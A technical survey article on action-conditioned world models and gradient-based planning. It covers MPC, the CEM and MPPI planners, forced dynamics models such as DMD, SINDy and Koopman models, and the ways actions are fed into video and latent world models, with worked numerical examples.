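# Action-conditioned world models and gradient-based planning through learned dynamics

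## Dynamics models, actions and planning

An action-conditioned world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and an action. A robot can use it to compare many possible movements without the wear, delay or danger of carrying them out. The model is usually a differentiable neural network, so a planner can compute how a small change to each action would change the predicted outcome, then repeatedly adjust the actions to better meet the planning objective. Researchers call this gradient-based planning. They test it and other planning methods in simulation and on recorded robot data such as RoboNet, an open collection of videos of robot arms.

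### States, actions and predictions

Take a point that slides along a line without friction. Its *state* is the information about the present that fixes its future motion, outside influences apart: here its position $x$ and its velocity $v$. At each time step an agent gives the point a push $a$, and the agent wants to bring it from rest at 0 to a target at 6. With unit mass and unit time steps, the motion follows

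$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

A function like this one, which gives the next state from the current state and the action, is a *dynamics model*. An *action* is an input that the agent chooses. *Forcing* is a broader term for any outside input that drives the system, whether or not anyone chooses it. The push and a gust of wind that adds to the velocity are both forcing, but the agent controls only the push, so a planner can vary the pushes but must treat the wind as given.

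A *world model* is a dynamics model learned from data, and most of the recent ones work from images. Suppose the agent has only a camera. An encoder then compresses each picture into a vector, the *latent state*, and a predictor does the work of the dynamics model on those vectors. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the two parts together:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t),$$

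where $o_t$ is the picture at time $t$ and the hat marks a prediction. Their latent state has 192 numbers, none of which need be a position or a velocity. A single photograph of the moving point would not show its speed, and their predictor in fact takes a short history of frames.

Applying the model repeatedly to its own output gives a *rollout*, a predicted trajectory. The number of steps ahead that the plan covers is the *horizon*, $H$. For the point, three pushes give a final position of

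$$x_3 = 3a_0 + 2a_1 + a_2.$$

The first push counts three times because the velocity it adds carries the point through all three steps. The *planning cost* is the number that the planner minimises, for instance $(x_3 - 6)^2$. In a latent space the usual cost is $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and $z_g$, the encoding of a picture of the goal. For the point, pushes of 1, 1 and 1 bring the cost to zero, and so do pushes of 2, 0 and 0. The point is still moving when it reaches the target, at a different speed in each case, but the cost contains no term for speed and so does not distinguish between the two plans.

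The actions and the starting state determine the whole rollout, so a planner can search over actions alone. This approach is called *shooting*, and it is the usual starting point for the planners compared in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat et al., 2026).

### Model predictive control

Learned models make errors, and in a rollout each prediction becomes the input to the next, so the errors build up. Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard defence. It is a loop:

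1. Observe the present state, or encode the present picture.
2. Search for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost over the horizon.
3. Execute the first action, or the first few.
4. Observe the result and plan again, usually starting from the unused part of the old plan.

Suppose that each push changes the real point's velocity by only nine tenths of what the model predicts. The planner chooses pushes of 1, 1 and 1. An agent that carries out all three without observing the point ends at 5.4 and misses by 0.6. An agent that observes the point after the first push finds it at 0.9 with velocity 0.9, where the model had predicted 1 for both. It replans the two remaining steps with the same model and chooses 1.1 and 1.1. It executes the first of these, observes again and chooses a last push of 1.32. The point ends at 5.87, a miss of 0.13. The miss is smaller even though the model hasn't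 improved, because each observation removes the prediction error built up so far and the last plan has to predict only one step ahead.

This is why Maes and colleagues execute only the first part of a plan. A longer horizon lets the planner account for later consequences, but it requires more computation and accumulates more error. Replanning cannot undo damage from the first action, and it helps less when it happens less often. Replanning frequency varies a good deal. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, replanned 40 times a second while driving a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, execute a whole plan of 25 environment steps before observing the environment again, so an episode contains at most two plans.

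### The two standard sampling planners

Step 2 of the loop does not specify a search method. Sampling-based planners try many action sequences in the model and use only the resulting costs. Two of them, the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), are the usual baselines for gradient-based planning.

CEM began as a technique for estimating the probability of rare events, and de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, wrote the standard introduction. For planning it runs as follows:

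1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every action in the plan.
2. Draw $K$ sequences from it.
3. Roll each sequence out through the model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the $M$ cheapest sequences, the *elites*.
5. Refit the Gaussian to the elites and return to step 2.

The refit is

$$\mu_{i+1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{E}_i} a^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma_{i+1}^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{E}_i}\left(a^{(k)} - \mu_{i+1}\right)^2,$$

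where $a^{(k)}$ is a whole action sequence, $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the elite set in round $i$, and the squaring applies to each action separately. As the elites come to resemble one another the Gaussian narrows, and the search concentrates. After a set number of rounds the planner returns the final mean or, in the version that *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) gives, the best sequence in the last elite set.

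A typical elite set is the best 10 of 100 sequences, a small sample for estimating the mean and spread of every action in a long plan. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) describes the common precaution of moving the mean only part of the way toward the elite mean, to $\alpha\mu_i + (1-\alpha)\mu_{\text{elite}}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Inside an MPC loop, CEM also starts each new search from the previous mean, shifted forward by one step.

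MPPI samples and scores sequences in the same way. It then keeps all of them and weights each by its cost $C_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left[-(C_k - C_{\min})/\tau\right]}{\sum_j \exp\left[-(C_j - C_{\min})/\tau\right]}, \qquad \mu_{i+1} = \sum_k w_k\, a^{(k)}.$$

The spread $\sigma$ stays fixed. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the planner favours low-cost sequences. When $\tau$ is near zero, the best sequence gets nearly all the weight, and when it is very high, the update is close to a plain average. Subtracting the lowest sampled cost, $C_{\min}$, leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the exponentials from all rounding to zero. Williams and colleagues derive the rule by defining an ideal distribution over action sequences, in which probability falls exponentially with cost, and moving the sampling distribution as close to it as possible. Their full version adds a penalty for large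 control inputs. An earlier paper, *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015), describes the result more simply as a reward-weighted average of random changes to the controls.

Four candidate plans for the point show the difference. Let them end at 0, 3, 5 and 8, with costs of 36, 9, 1 and 4. CEM with two elites averages the plans that end at 5 and 8, and its new mean plan ends at 6.5. MPPI with a temperature of 4 gives the same two plans weights of about 0.62 and 0.29, gives the plan that ends at 3 most of the rest, and arrives at a mean plan that ends at 5.7. (Averaging plans averages their end points here only because the final position is a weighted sum of the pushes. In a neural network the average of two good plans can be a bad one.)

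Neither planner needs derivatives, so the cost can jump suddenly, as it does when a car leaves the track, and a designer can build hard limits on steering or force into the model. However, both planners need many predictions. Williams and colleagues sample 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, which takes about 4.8 million model queries a second. Image-based models are too slow for that. At their largest setting, Fu and Ning use 256 candidates, 30 rounds and a horizon of five model steps, which still requires 38,400 one-step predictions for each plan.

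### What a gradient-based planner adds

A gradient-based planner also uses how the cost changes with each action. Suppose the initial plan for the point has no pushes. The rollout ends at 0, and a sampling planner gets only its cost, 36. The derivatives also show that an extra unit of the first push would move the end point forward by 3, of the second by 2, and of the third by 1. A gradient step therefore increases all three pushes, the first one most. In *Bilinear World Models*, Pariente, Boero and colleagues (2026) attribute much of CEM's heavy computation to the fact that it ignores this sensitivity, especially when the horizon is long or each action has many components.

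The derivative is available because a neural network is a composition of simple operations with known derivatives, and software can apply the chain rule backwards through all of them. A physical robot produces only the outcome of the movement it made. To measure the corresponding derivatives on hardware, an engineer would have to restore the robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state and repeat the movement with one number slightly altered, once for every number in the plan. The network's derivatives are useful on the robot only to the extent that the network and the robot respond alike to a change of action, which requires more than accurate prediction of recorded movements.

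### Origins

In *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), Nguyen and Widrow used two neural networks to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. The emulator learned from random steering to predict the truck's next state, and the controller steered. At the end of each run, Nguyen and Widrow propagated the truck's final error backwards through the emulator, step by step, to find how each steering signal should have differed. They explain that they could not use the real truck in place of the emulator because "the error cannot be propagated through it". Training took about 20,000 runs, and near the end the typical error in the trailer's sideways position was about 3 per cent of a truck length.

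Michael Jordan, then at MIT, developed the same idea and called it forward modelling. Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, present it as a general way to apply supervised learning when an unknown dynamical system stands between the actions and the desired outcomes. Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, used it to balance a pole on a cart and succeeded in 18 of 20 simulations. They also noticed that while a controller is in charge, the action is a function of the state, so a network can predict well from the state and attach arbitrary weights to the action. Its derivatives with respect to the action would then be meaningless. In their experience ordinary training tended to avoid this problem, and they made it even less likely by raising the learning rate on the connections from the action.

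Both groups trained a controller, a network that turns states into actions. Thrun, Moller and Linden, in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, optimised the plan itself, using essentially the modern method. They chained together copies of a learned model, one for each time step, and computed the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to every action. They used this gradient to adjust the plan gradually, executed the first action and began again. With a horizon of four time steps, a simulated robot arm learned to intercept a rolling ball instead of chasing it. When they changed the objective, the arm approached the ball from above, even though the model had not been retrained. They warned that gradient descent can get stuck in local minima. In pole balancing, the reward was all or nothing, and the more accurately the model learned that sudden jump, the more the gradient vanished.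 They therefore predicted with the accurate network and took gradients from a second, smoother one.

Models that work from images came later. Pariente and colleagues trace the current line of research to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and to PlaNet (2018), which learned latent states by reconstructing the pixels of each frame. PlaNet planned with CEM, although its model was a neural network. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) criticizes this approach because random sampling discards gradients that the model could supply.

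### Two questions to keep apart

When a robot reaches its goal by gradient-based planning, the model was good enough to plan with and the gradient found a good plan in it. PlaNet is evidence that a learned model can be good enough, but it doesn't test whether gradients can find good plans, because it searches for actions by sampling. A failure can come from the model or the planner, since a planner can miss a good plan in an excellent model or find the best plan in a bad one. To separate these causes, researchers can hold the model fixed and change the planner.

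Fu and Ning compared all three planners on the LeWorldModel architecture in two simulated tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a block into a set position, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Each success rate below is an average over three runs of 50 episodes, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Planner | Push-T (%) | Cube (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting plan, no search | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.7 ± 7.0 |
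| MPPI, 256 candidates | 60.7 ± 4.2 | 64.0 ± 9.2 |
| CEM, 256 candidates | 87.3 ± 4.2 | 64.0 ± 11.1 |
| Gradient descent | 85.3 ± 5.0 | 59.3 ± 8.1 |

On Push-T the learned model is clearly useful, since the starting plan never succeeds and every planner succeeds in at least some episodes. The case for using gradients is weaker, because gradient descent does only about as well as CEM, though much better than MPPI. The choice of search method therefore matters nearly as much on this task as having a model. The Cube results should be read with more caution. A plan of zeros succeeds in 45 per cent of episodes, search adds 15 to 19 points, and the differences between planners are smaller than the spread between runs. Gradient descent used far fewer rollouts than CEM, making 100 successive adjustments to a single plan while CEM evaluated 7,680 candidates, but each adjustment also needs a backward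 pass through the model.

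## Adding forces and controls to learned equations of motion

Many learned models of motion have no place for an action. A researcher who has recorded a swinging pendulum or a flowing liquid can fit an *unforced* model,

$$x' = f(x),$$

where $x$ now stands for the whole state and $x'$ for the state one time step later. This model gives each state exactly one future, so a planner has nothing to vary. It can also be wrong about the system itself. If something pushed the system during the recording, the fit attributes the effect of the pushes to the state.

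Three transitions are enough to show both problems. Take a system whose state is a single number, and write $u$ for the input, as control engineers do. From $x=1$ with $u=0$ the system moves to 0.9, from $x=0$ with $u=1$ to 0.5, and from $x=1$ with $u=1$ to 1.4. In the model $x' = ax + bu$, the first transition gives $a=0.9$ and the second gives $b=0.5$. The third agrees with both, since 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The fitted system is

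$$x' = 0.9x + 0.5u.$$

Consider a system that follows $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the input and $x'$ is the next state. Without input, the state loses a tenth of its value at each step. To move it from 1 to 2 in one step, a planner needs an input of (2 − 0.9)/0.5 = 2.2. Suppose the training data contain two transitions from $x = 1$, one with $u = 0$ that leads to 0.9 and one with $u = 1$ that leads to 1.4. Dropping the input column and fitting $x' = ax$ by least squares gives $a = 1.15$, the average of 0.9 and 1.4. A planner can't use that model to steer toward 2 because it has no input, and it predicts 15 per cent growth per step for a system that decays without input.

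### Four forms of input

| Form | Next state | Change in $x'$ per unit of input | Cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $Ax + Bu$ | $B$, the same in every state | an effect that depends on the state |
| Bilinear | $Ax + Bu + \sum_i u_i N_i x$ | $B$ plus a part proportional to the state | other kinds of dependence on the state |
| Control-affine | $f(x) + g(x)u$ | $g(x)$, any function of the state | an effect that levels off or reverses as the input grows |
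| General | $f(x,u)$ | depends on both $x$ and $u$ | no such limit |

Only the last of the three transitions tests whether the effect of the input depends on the state. If it had ended at 1.7, the best linear fit would have been $x' = 1.0x + 0.6u$, which misses every transition by 0.1. Adding a product term gives $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u + 0.3xu$, which fits all three exactly. A unit of input then adds 0.5 at $x=0$ and 0.8 at $x=1$.

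Models of wheeled robots need this kind of dependence because a forward command moves the robot east when it faces east and north when it faces north. A constant matrix $B$ cannot express this, but a control-affine model can if $g(x)$ contains the cosine and sine of the heading.

A control-affine model still makes the effect proportional to the input, which is wrong for some machines. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton, 2017) uses a polynomial model of the F-8 fighter aircraft in which $u$ is the deflection of the tail. When the angle of attack is zero, the tail contributes $-20.967u + 61.1u^3$ to the pitch acceleration. The slope of this expression changes sign at a deflection of about 0.34 radians, or 19 degrees. A control-affine model fitted to small deflections would keep the original sign beyond that angle, and a planner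 following its derivative would push the tail the wrong way.

The general form avoids the error, but it needs data covering many combinations of state and input, and it makes planning harder. With a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic cost, planning is a convex problem that a solver can finish quickly without a starting guess. With a general model, the problem may not be convex, so the solver may take longer or need a good starting guess.

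### Linear models from snapshots

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) came from fluid mechanics. It finds the matrix $A$ that best maps each recorded snapshot to the next one. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, added the input. One of their motivating cases is an epidemic, where the state is the number of infections in each place and the input is the number of vaccinations. They put the states in the columns of a matrix $X$, the following states in $X'$ and the inputs in $U$, and solve

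$$\begin{bmatrix} A & B \end{bmatrix} = X' \begin{bmatrix} X \\ U \end{bmatrix}^{\dagger},$$

where the dagger marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that gives the least-squares solution. With $X = (1, 0, 1)$, $U = (0, 1, 1)$ and $X' = (0.9, 0.5, 1.4)$, this is the fit worked out above.

A fluid snapshot can hold millions of numbers, which makes $A$ too large to store. Proctor and colleagues therefore compress the data with two singular value decompositions, one of the stacked states and inputs and one of $X'$. The second supplies the reduced coordinates, because the directions found by the first mix states with inputs. *Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) uses this method to build small models of the vortices that a flow sheds behind an obstacle.

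Recording the input is not enough when a controller computes it from the state, the difficulty that Jordan and Jacobs met in pole balancing. Proctor and colleagues give an example in which a quantity $x$ would grow by a factor of $a = 1.5$ at each step, but a controller always applies $u = -x$, so its recorded values are 4, 2, 1, 0.5. Plain DMD finds a stable system with a factor of 0.5. The new method recovers 1.5 if it is given the input's true coefficient, $b = 1$. Without that value, the data determine only the difference $a - b = 0.5$. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, describe the usual remedy of adding random noise or an occasional kick to the controller's commands. They tried it on the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection, and their fitted model predicted the response to a periodic forcing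 absent from the training data.

### Sparse regression

Brunton and colleagues developed SINDy with control to find nonlinear equations that a person could read. The method starts with a library of candidate terms in the state and the input, such as $x$, $u$, $x^2$, $xu$ and $\sin u$, and looks for a few that explain the data. One common procedure fits all the coefficients by least squares, sets the small ones to zero, refits the rest and repeats. Given the three transitions and a library of $x$, $u$ and $xu$, the regression gives $xu$ a coefficient of zero.

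In one test, Brunton and colleagues simulated predators and prey and added $u^2$, the square of the input, to the growth of the prey. The regression produced an unstable model when it left out the input, but recovered the equations to within machine precision when it included the input and the measurements had no noise. The discrete-time version of the method reduces to DMD with control if the library is linear and the fit has no penalty on the number of terms.

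Kaiser and colleagues used the fitted equations for MPC on a similar predator–prey system. Fourteen training samples were enough for good control, while a neural network needed far more data and took 37 times as long to run in the controller. The comparison favours SINDy because the true equations are short polynomials whose terms were in its library. More surprisingly, a linear DMD model that predicted the Lorenz system badly still steered it to a fixed point and held it there. The controller looked only 0.1 time units ahead and replanned constantly, so a model can be good enough for MPC even if its longer forecasts are poor.

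### Koopman models

Koopman models describe a nonlinear system by linear equations in a longer list of coordinates, called the lifted state. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, give an example:

$$x_1' = x_1 + x_2^2 + u, \qquad x_2' = 0.9x_2.$$

The square makes the system nonlinear. But $x_2^2$ is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, so the system is exactly linear in the coordinates $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_2^2$, with an ordinary $Bu$ term.

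This works because the input never reaches $x_2$. If the input pushes $x_2$ as well, so that $x_2' = 0.9x_2 + u$, the third coordinate obeys

$$(x_2')^2 = 0.81x_2^2 + 1.8x_2u + u^2,$$

which contains a product of state and input and a square of the input. In continuous time only the product appears, since the rate of change of $x_2^2$ is $2x_2\dot x_2$ and $\dot x_2$ contains $u$ once. Bruder, Fu and Vasudevan (2020), in *Advantages of Bilinear Koopman Realizations for the Modeling and Control of Systems*, generalise this argument. Every control-affine system has a bilinear form, although the list of coordinates may have to be infinite. A linear form may not exist however long the list.

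They tested the difference on a simulated arm with three joints. The linear model barely improved when it went from 10 to 927 terms, whereas the bilinear and nonlinear models improved steadily as they grew. The arm then had to trace a letter M under MPC. Its average tracking error with the linear model was more than 15 times its error with either of the other two. The nonlinear model was accurate, but planning with it took over 500 times as long as with either alternative, too slow for a controller that must act every 50 milliseconds. The bilinear controller was nearly as accurate. It was also fast, because it held the lifted state constant in the product terms during each planning round and so solved a linear problem. *K-PWM* (2026) applies the bilinear form to latent world models.

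Bilinear models also failed on an electric motor simulated by Mezić and colleagues, in which the input acts through a function that rises and falls as the command grows. The linear and bilinear models had median errors of 0.276 and 0.272, while two models that include nonlinear functions of the input reduced the error to about 0.011. But on a forced oscillator with a simple additive input, one of those two models had about half the linear model's median error and the largest worst-case error of any model, which occurred on a starting point unlike the training data.

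### Inputs between time steps

Physical laws usually give rates of change. A neural differential equation uses a network for the rate, $\dot x = f_\theta(x,u)$, and a numerical solver adds up the changes to predict a trajectory. Designers can choose how much structure to build into the network. *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) uses separate networks for $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ in $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. Djeumou, Neary and Topcu (2023), in *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data*, kept the known rigid-body equations of a six-rotor drone and learned only the uncertain parts, such as the relation between motor command and thrust. They also added a noise term that grows with distance from the training data. Using a model trained on three minutes of flight data, their controller tracked manoeuvres at nearly twice the highest speed in that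 data.

A solver evaluates the network at many moments between recorded time steps and needs a value of $u$ at each of them. One early solution, in *Unsupervised Learning of Lagrangian Dynamics from Images for Prediction and Control* (2020), appends the input to the state and sets its rate of change to zero, which requires a constant input throughout each training trajectory. In *No Need for Interactions* (2021), the solver instead gets the current input at every internal step from a *zero-order hold*, a function that keeps each command constant until the next one.

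The effect of an action depends on how the input is assumed to vary during a time step. Suppose that $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$ gives the next state of a continuous linear system under a zero-order hold, which keeps the input constant during the step. An input held at 1 adds 0.5 to the next state, but one that rises steadily from 0 to 1 adds only about 0.25. A model fitted under one convention and used under the other would therefore mispredict the effect of that action by a factor of about two.

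Most robots receive commands that stay constant over each interval, so the hold is the natural choice for them. But in *Data-Driven Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Robots Based on a Bilinear Koopman Realization*, Rosenfelder, Bold and colleagues (2024) point out that under the hold, a wheeled robot's exact step-to-step model is not control-affine, even though its continuous model is. A robot that drives and turns during the same interval follows an arc, so its sideways displacement depends on the product of the two commands. The departure from control-affine form shrinks with the square of the interval, and on real robots the researchers' bilinear models were accurate enough for high-precision MPC.

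Neural controlled differential equations treat the input as a continuous path and let its rate of change drive the state. "Controlled" refers to this driving path, which may come from measurements rather than chosen actions. *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Online Prediction Tasks* (2021) compares ways to interpolate the path between samples. Natural cubic splines are smooth but use later samples, so they don't suit live prediction. Straight lines are simpler, but their slope jumps at each sample, and *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) warns that solvers with adaptive step sizes handle such jumps poorly. A planner already has the later inputs of its candidate plan, so it can use splines, but it needs the interpolation that matches what the motors will do.

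### Forcing in fields and particles

The state can also be a field, such as the temperature along a rod. A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, here the present field to a later one. Forcing is then a second function, for example the heater power at every point, and the simplest way to include it is as an extra input channel. In *Learning to Solve Optimization Problems Constrained with Partial Differential Equations* (2025), one network receives the state $y_t$ and the control $u_t$, both sampled on a grid, and produces coefficients $b_k$. A second network turns a position $s$ into features $\tau_k$. The predicted field is

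$$\hat y_{t+1}(s) = \sum_k b_k(y_t, u_t)\,\tau_k(s).$$

The training trajectories come from a conventional solver run under many different time-varying controls.

Yang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *STCO*, observe that many neural operators receive only past states and fixed properties of the problem. The future motion of a body in a flow, the inflow and the applied force can't be determined from these inputs. Their model therefore receives each of these quantities at the time it predicts, through a separate route. Once a model takes the forcing as an input, a planner can adjust that forcing. For example, *Employing Deep Neural Operators for PDE control by decoupling training and optimization* (2025) trains one operator and reuses it to find controls for several targets.

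Graph network simulators represent sand, liquid or cloth as particles. Each particle is a node, edges join nearby particles, and the network passes messages along the edges to predict each particle's acceleration. A robot's action is represented through the nodes it moves. In the basic method, described in *Optimal Control of Granular Material* (2023), the particles of a rigid tool follow a prescribed motion and the network predicts only the grains' motion. For liquids, *Learning Particle Dynamics Subject to Rigid Body Manipulations Using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) prescribes the position and orientation of each moving container or tool. In *AIM* (2026), a simulator for soft objects, the action is a set of displacements for control points, and edges carry their effect to the object's particles. A mesh-based simulator can likewise prescribe the motion of boundary nodes. Engineers can also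 use gradients from such simulators to optimise a tool's shape.

When edges depend on distance, a tool too far from the grains has no edge to them. A small change in the tool's motion then has no effect on the next-step prediction for the grains, so the derivative of that prediction with respect to the tool's motion is zero.

### Known forcing and chosen forcing

Learned emulators of weather and climate also have forcing inputs, such as incoming sunlight, sea-surface temperature or the concentration of carbon dioxide. A forcing enters the equations the same way an action does. *SLiDE* (2026), which forecasts time series with outside inputs, starts from the Koopman theory that control engineers use. But a forecaster takes the forcing as known and needs accurate predictions only for the combinations of state and forcing that occur.

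Forecasting requires less of a model than planning does. Sunlight follows the seasons, and the temperature field also indicates the season, so a network could forecast well while giving the sunlight channel almost no weight. If a researcher then used the emulator to choose how much to dim the sun, sunlight would become an action, and the model could wrongly predict that dimming does almost nothing.

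## Feeding actions to video and latent-space models

The action is a large part of the input to a model with two or three state variables, but a tiny part of the input to an image model. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) use an encoder that divides each frame into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, for a total of 98,304. The action in their Push-T model has 10 numbers. Much of an image stays the same from one frame to the next, so a network can predict most of the next frame without using the action. The designer therefore has to choose where the action enters the network and how it changes the image features.

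### Concatenation and tiling

The simplest method appends the action $a$ to a feature vector $h$. The next layer then computes

$$W\begin{bmatrix} h \\ a \end{bmatrix} = W_h h + W_a a.$$

The action adds the same vector $W_a a$ whatever the image shows, as $Bu$ does in a linear dynamics model. Only the nonlinear operations that follow can make the action's effect depend on the state.

If the model uses a grid of features, the designer copies the action to every position, which is called tiling. An action with two components becomes two extra channels, each constant across the grid. Every position receives the action, even those that show the wall behind the robot, so later layers have to learn where it matters.

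A transformer represents each image patch as a vector called a token. DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a frozen image encoder, appends a short embedding of the action to every image token. Terver and colleagues call this feature conditioning. With 384 image features and 10 action features, the action takes up 2.5 per cent of each token. With 1,024 image features and the same 10 action features, its share drops to 1 per cent, so the action embedding should grow with the model.

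### Multiplying features by the action

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, predicted game frames from joystick commands. They multiplied the features by the action:

$$h'_i = \sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_j\, a_k + b_i.$$

An Atari command is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each command in effect selects its own weight matrix. The full array $W_{ijk}$ would be very large, and they replaced it with three ordinary matrices,

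$$h' = W_3\left[(W_1 h) \odot (W_2 a)\right] + b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. This is the product term of a bilinear model, applied to learned features. It suits Atari, where doing nothing is a command with its own 1. A robot's command can be zero in every component, and the formula would then erase the image and leave only $b$. A designer can prevent this by appending a constant 1 to the action.

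### Predicting how pixels move

Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, changed what the network produces. They tiled the robot's state and action over a small feature map inside the network, but the network's output described motion instead of a finished picture. In one version it produces several small filters $k_c$ and masks $m_c$, and the next image is

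$$\hat I_{t+1} = \sum_c m_c \odot (k_c * I_t),$$

where $*$ is convolution. The entries of each filter are non-negative and sum to 1, so a filter moves pixels a short way, perhaps with some blur. One filter might shift pixels two places to the left while its mask limits the shift to the gripper and the block that it pushes. Because the model copies the block's appearance from the last frame, it can predict the motion of objects that were not in its training data. Copying fails when the arm uncovers something that the last frame did not show.

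### Actions as separate tokens

A transformer can also receive the action as one more token in the sequence. V-JEPA-2-AC, a robot world model from Meta, uses this method, which Terver and colleagues call sequence conditioning. In self-attention, each token takes in a weighted mixture of the others, so a patch that shows the gripper can draw on the action token much more heavily than a background patch does. The action is one token in 257, but learned attention weights can give it much more influence than its share of the input.

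Cross-attention keeps the actions in a separate list. Each image token $h_i$ produces a query $q_i$, each action token produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the layer computes

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_j \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}\, v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. If there is only one action token, its weight is always 1 and every patch receives the same vector. Cross-attention then amounts to adding the action, and it becomes selective only with several action tokens. *AdaPolicy* (2026) describes a four-layer cross-attention predictor that combines 32 observation tokens with a block of five actions. CEM planning with this predictor reached the goal in 23.1 per cent of trials on seven simulated tasks, against 17.4 per cent with a baseline's features. That comparison tests the features and says nothing about cross-attention, because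 both sides used it.

### Scaling and shifting

Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) uses a small network to turn the action into a scale and a shift for every feature. Adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN) does the same after a standard transformer operation, $\mathrm{LN}$, that gives each token's features a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

$$h' = (1+\gamma(a)) \odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \beta(a).$$

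The shift $\beta$ adds to the features, as concatenation does, and the scale $\gamma$ multiplies them, as in the Atari model. Each transformer block has its own scale and shift, so information about the action reaches every block directly instead of having to pass through all the earlier layers. The method needs no extra tokens or wider features. However, all patches receive the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so other layers must still determine which parts of the image the action affects.

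Some models start with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at zero. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) does this, with a 192-dimensional action embedding that acts on all six layers of the predictor. Such a model ignores the action at the start of training, so the derivative of its prediction with respect to the action is zero. The derivative grows only as the action proves useful for reducing the training error.

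### Which method works best

Terver and colleagues compared feature conditioning, sequence conditioning and AdaLN as part of a larger study of design choices. They started from DINO-WM with a six-layer predictor and changed one component at a time. They tested five variants: sequence conditioning, feature conditioning with two ways of encoding each patch's position, and AdaLN with and without the zero start. They always planned with CEM, which performed best overall in their separate comparison of planners.

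The tasks included moving a dot through a maze or a door in a wall, pushing a block (Push-T), and reaching with a simulated arm (Metaworld). The researchers also trained models on DROID, a dataset of real robot-arm recordings, and tested them on new real videos and, without further training, in a simulated kitchen called Robocasa. For most tasks they ran 96 planning episodes after every training epoch and averaged the success rates of the last ten epochs.

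AdaLN had a slightly better average than feature or sequence conditioning, but feature conditioning did best on Metaworld. Zero-initialized AdaLN had a higher average than ordinary AdaLN, but it did worse on DROID, Push-T and the maze, where the measurements were least noisy, so Terver and colleagues chose ordinary AdaLN for their final model. A slight advantage is hard to establish on the noisier tasks, because the final model's success rate had a standard deviation of 9 points on Metaworld reaching and 17 on Robocasa reaching. That model succeeded on 79 per cent of Wall trials, compared with 64 per cent for DINO-WM, but it also had a different training loss and used the robot's own position readings, so the gain can't be credited to AdaLN.

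The comparison had another weakness, because feature conditioning gave the action a larger share of the input than sequence conditioning did. Terver and colleagues therefore ran a second test with smaller images of 64 patches, where both methods gave the action the same share (1 token in 65 for sequence conditioning and 16 numbers in 1,040 for feature conditioning). Sequence conditioning did better on DROID, Robocasa and Metaworld, feature conditioning did much better on Wall, and the two were about equal on the maze and Push-T. Metaworld had favoured feature conditioning in the first test, so the better method depends on the rest of the model as well as on the task.

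The Wall result matters most for planning because it shows a difference that prediction error on recorded actions did not reveal. The two models had identical prediction losses on training and validation data, but the planner sometimes chose extremely large actions with the sequence-conditioned model and consistently chose moderate ones with the other. Terver and colleagues suggest that simple spatial tasks favour the direct route from action to patch, but they have not established the cause.

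Some video generators also use AdaLN. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to supply actions to a robot video model, and adds training losses to make the generated robot follow its commands more closely. One of these losses trains an extra network to predict the gripper's movement from the video model's internal features, which pushes those features to represent what the actions do. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) shows a few selected examples in which another model tracks the gripper and nearby objects more closely than an AdaLN version does, but these are only weak evidence against AdaLN.

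### Joint or gripper coordinates

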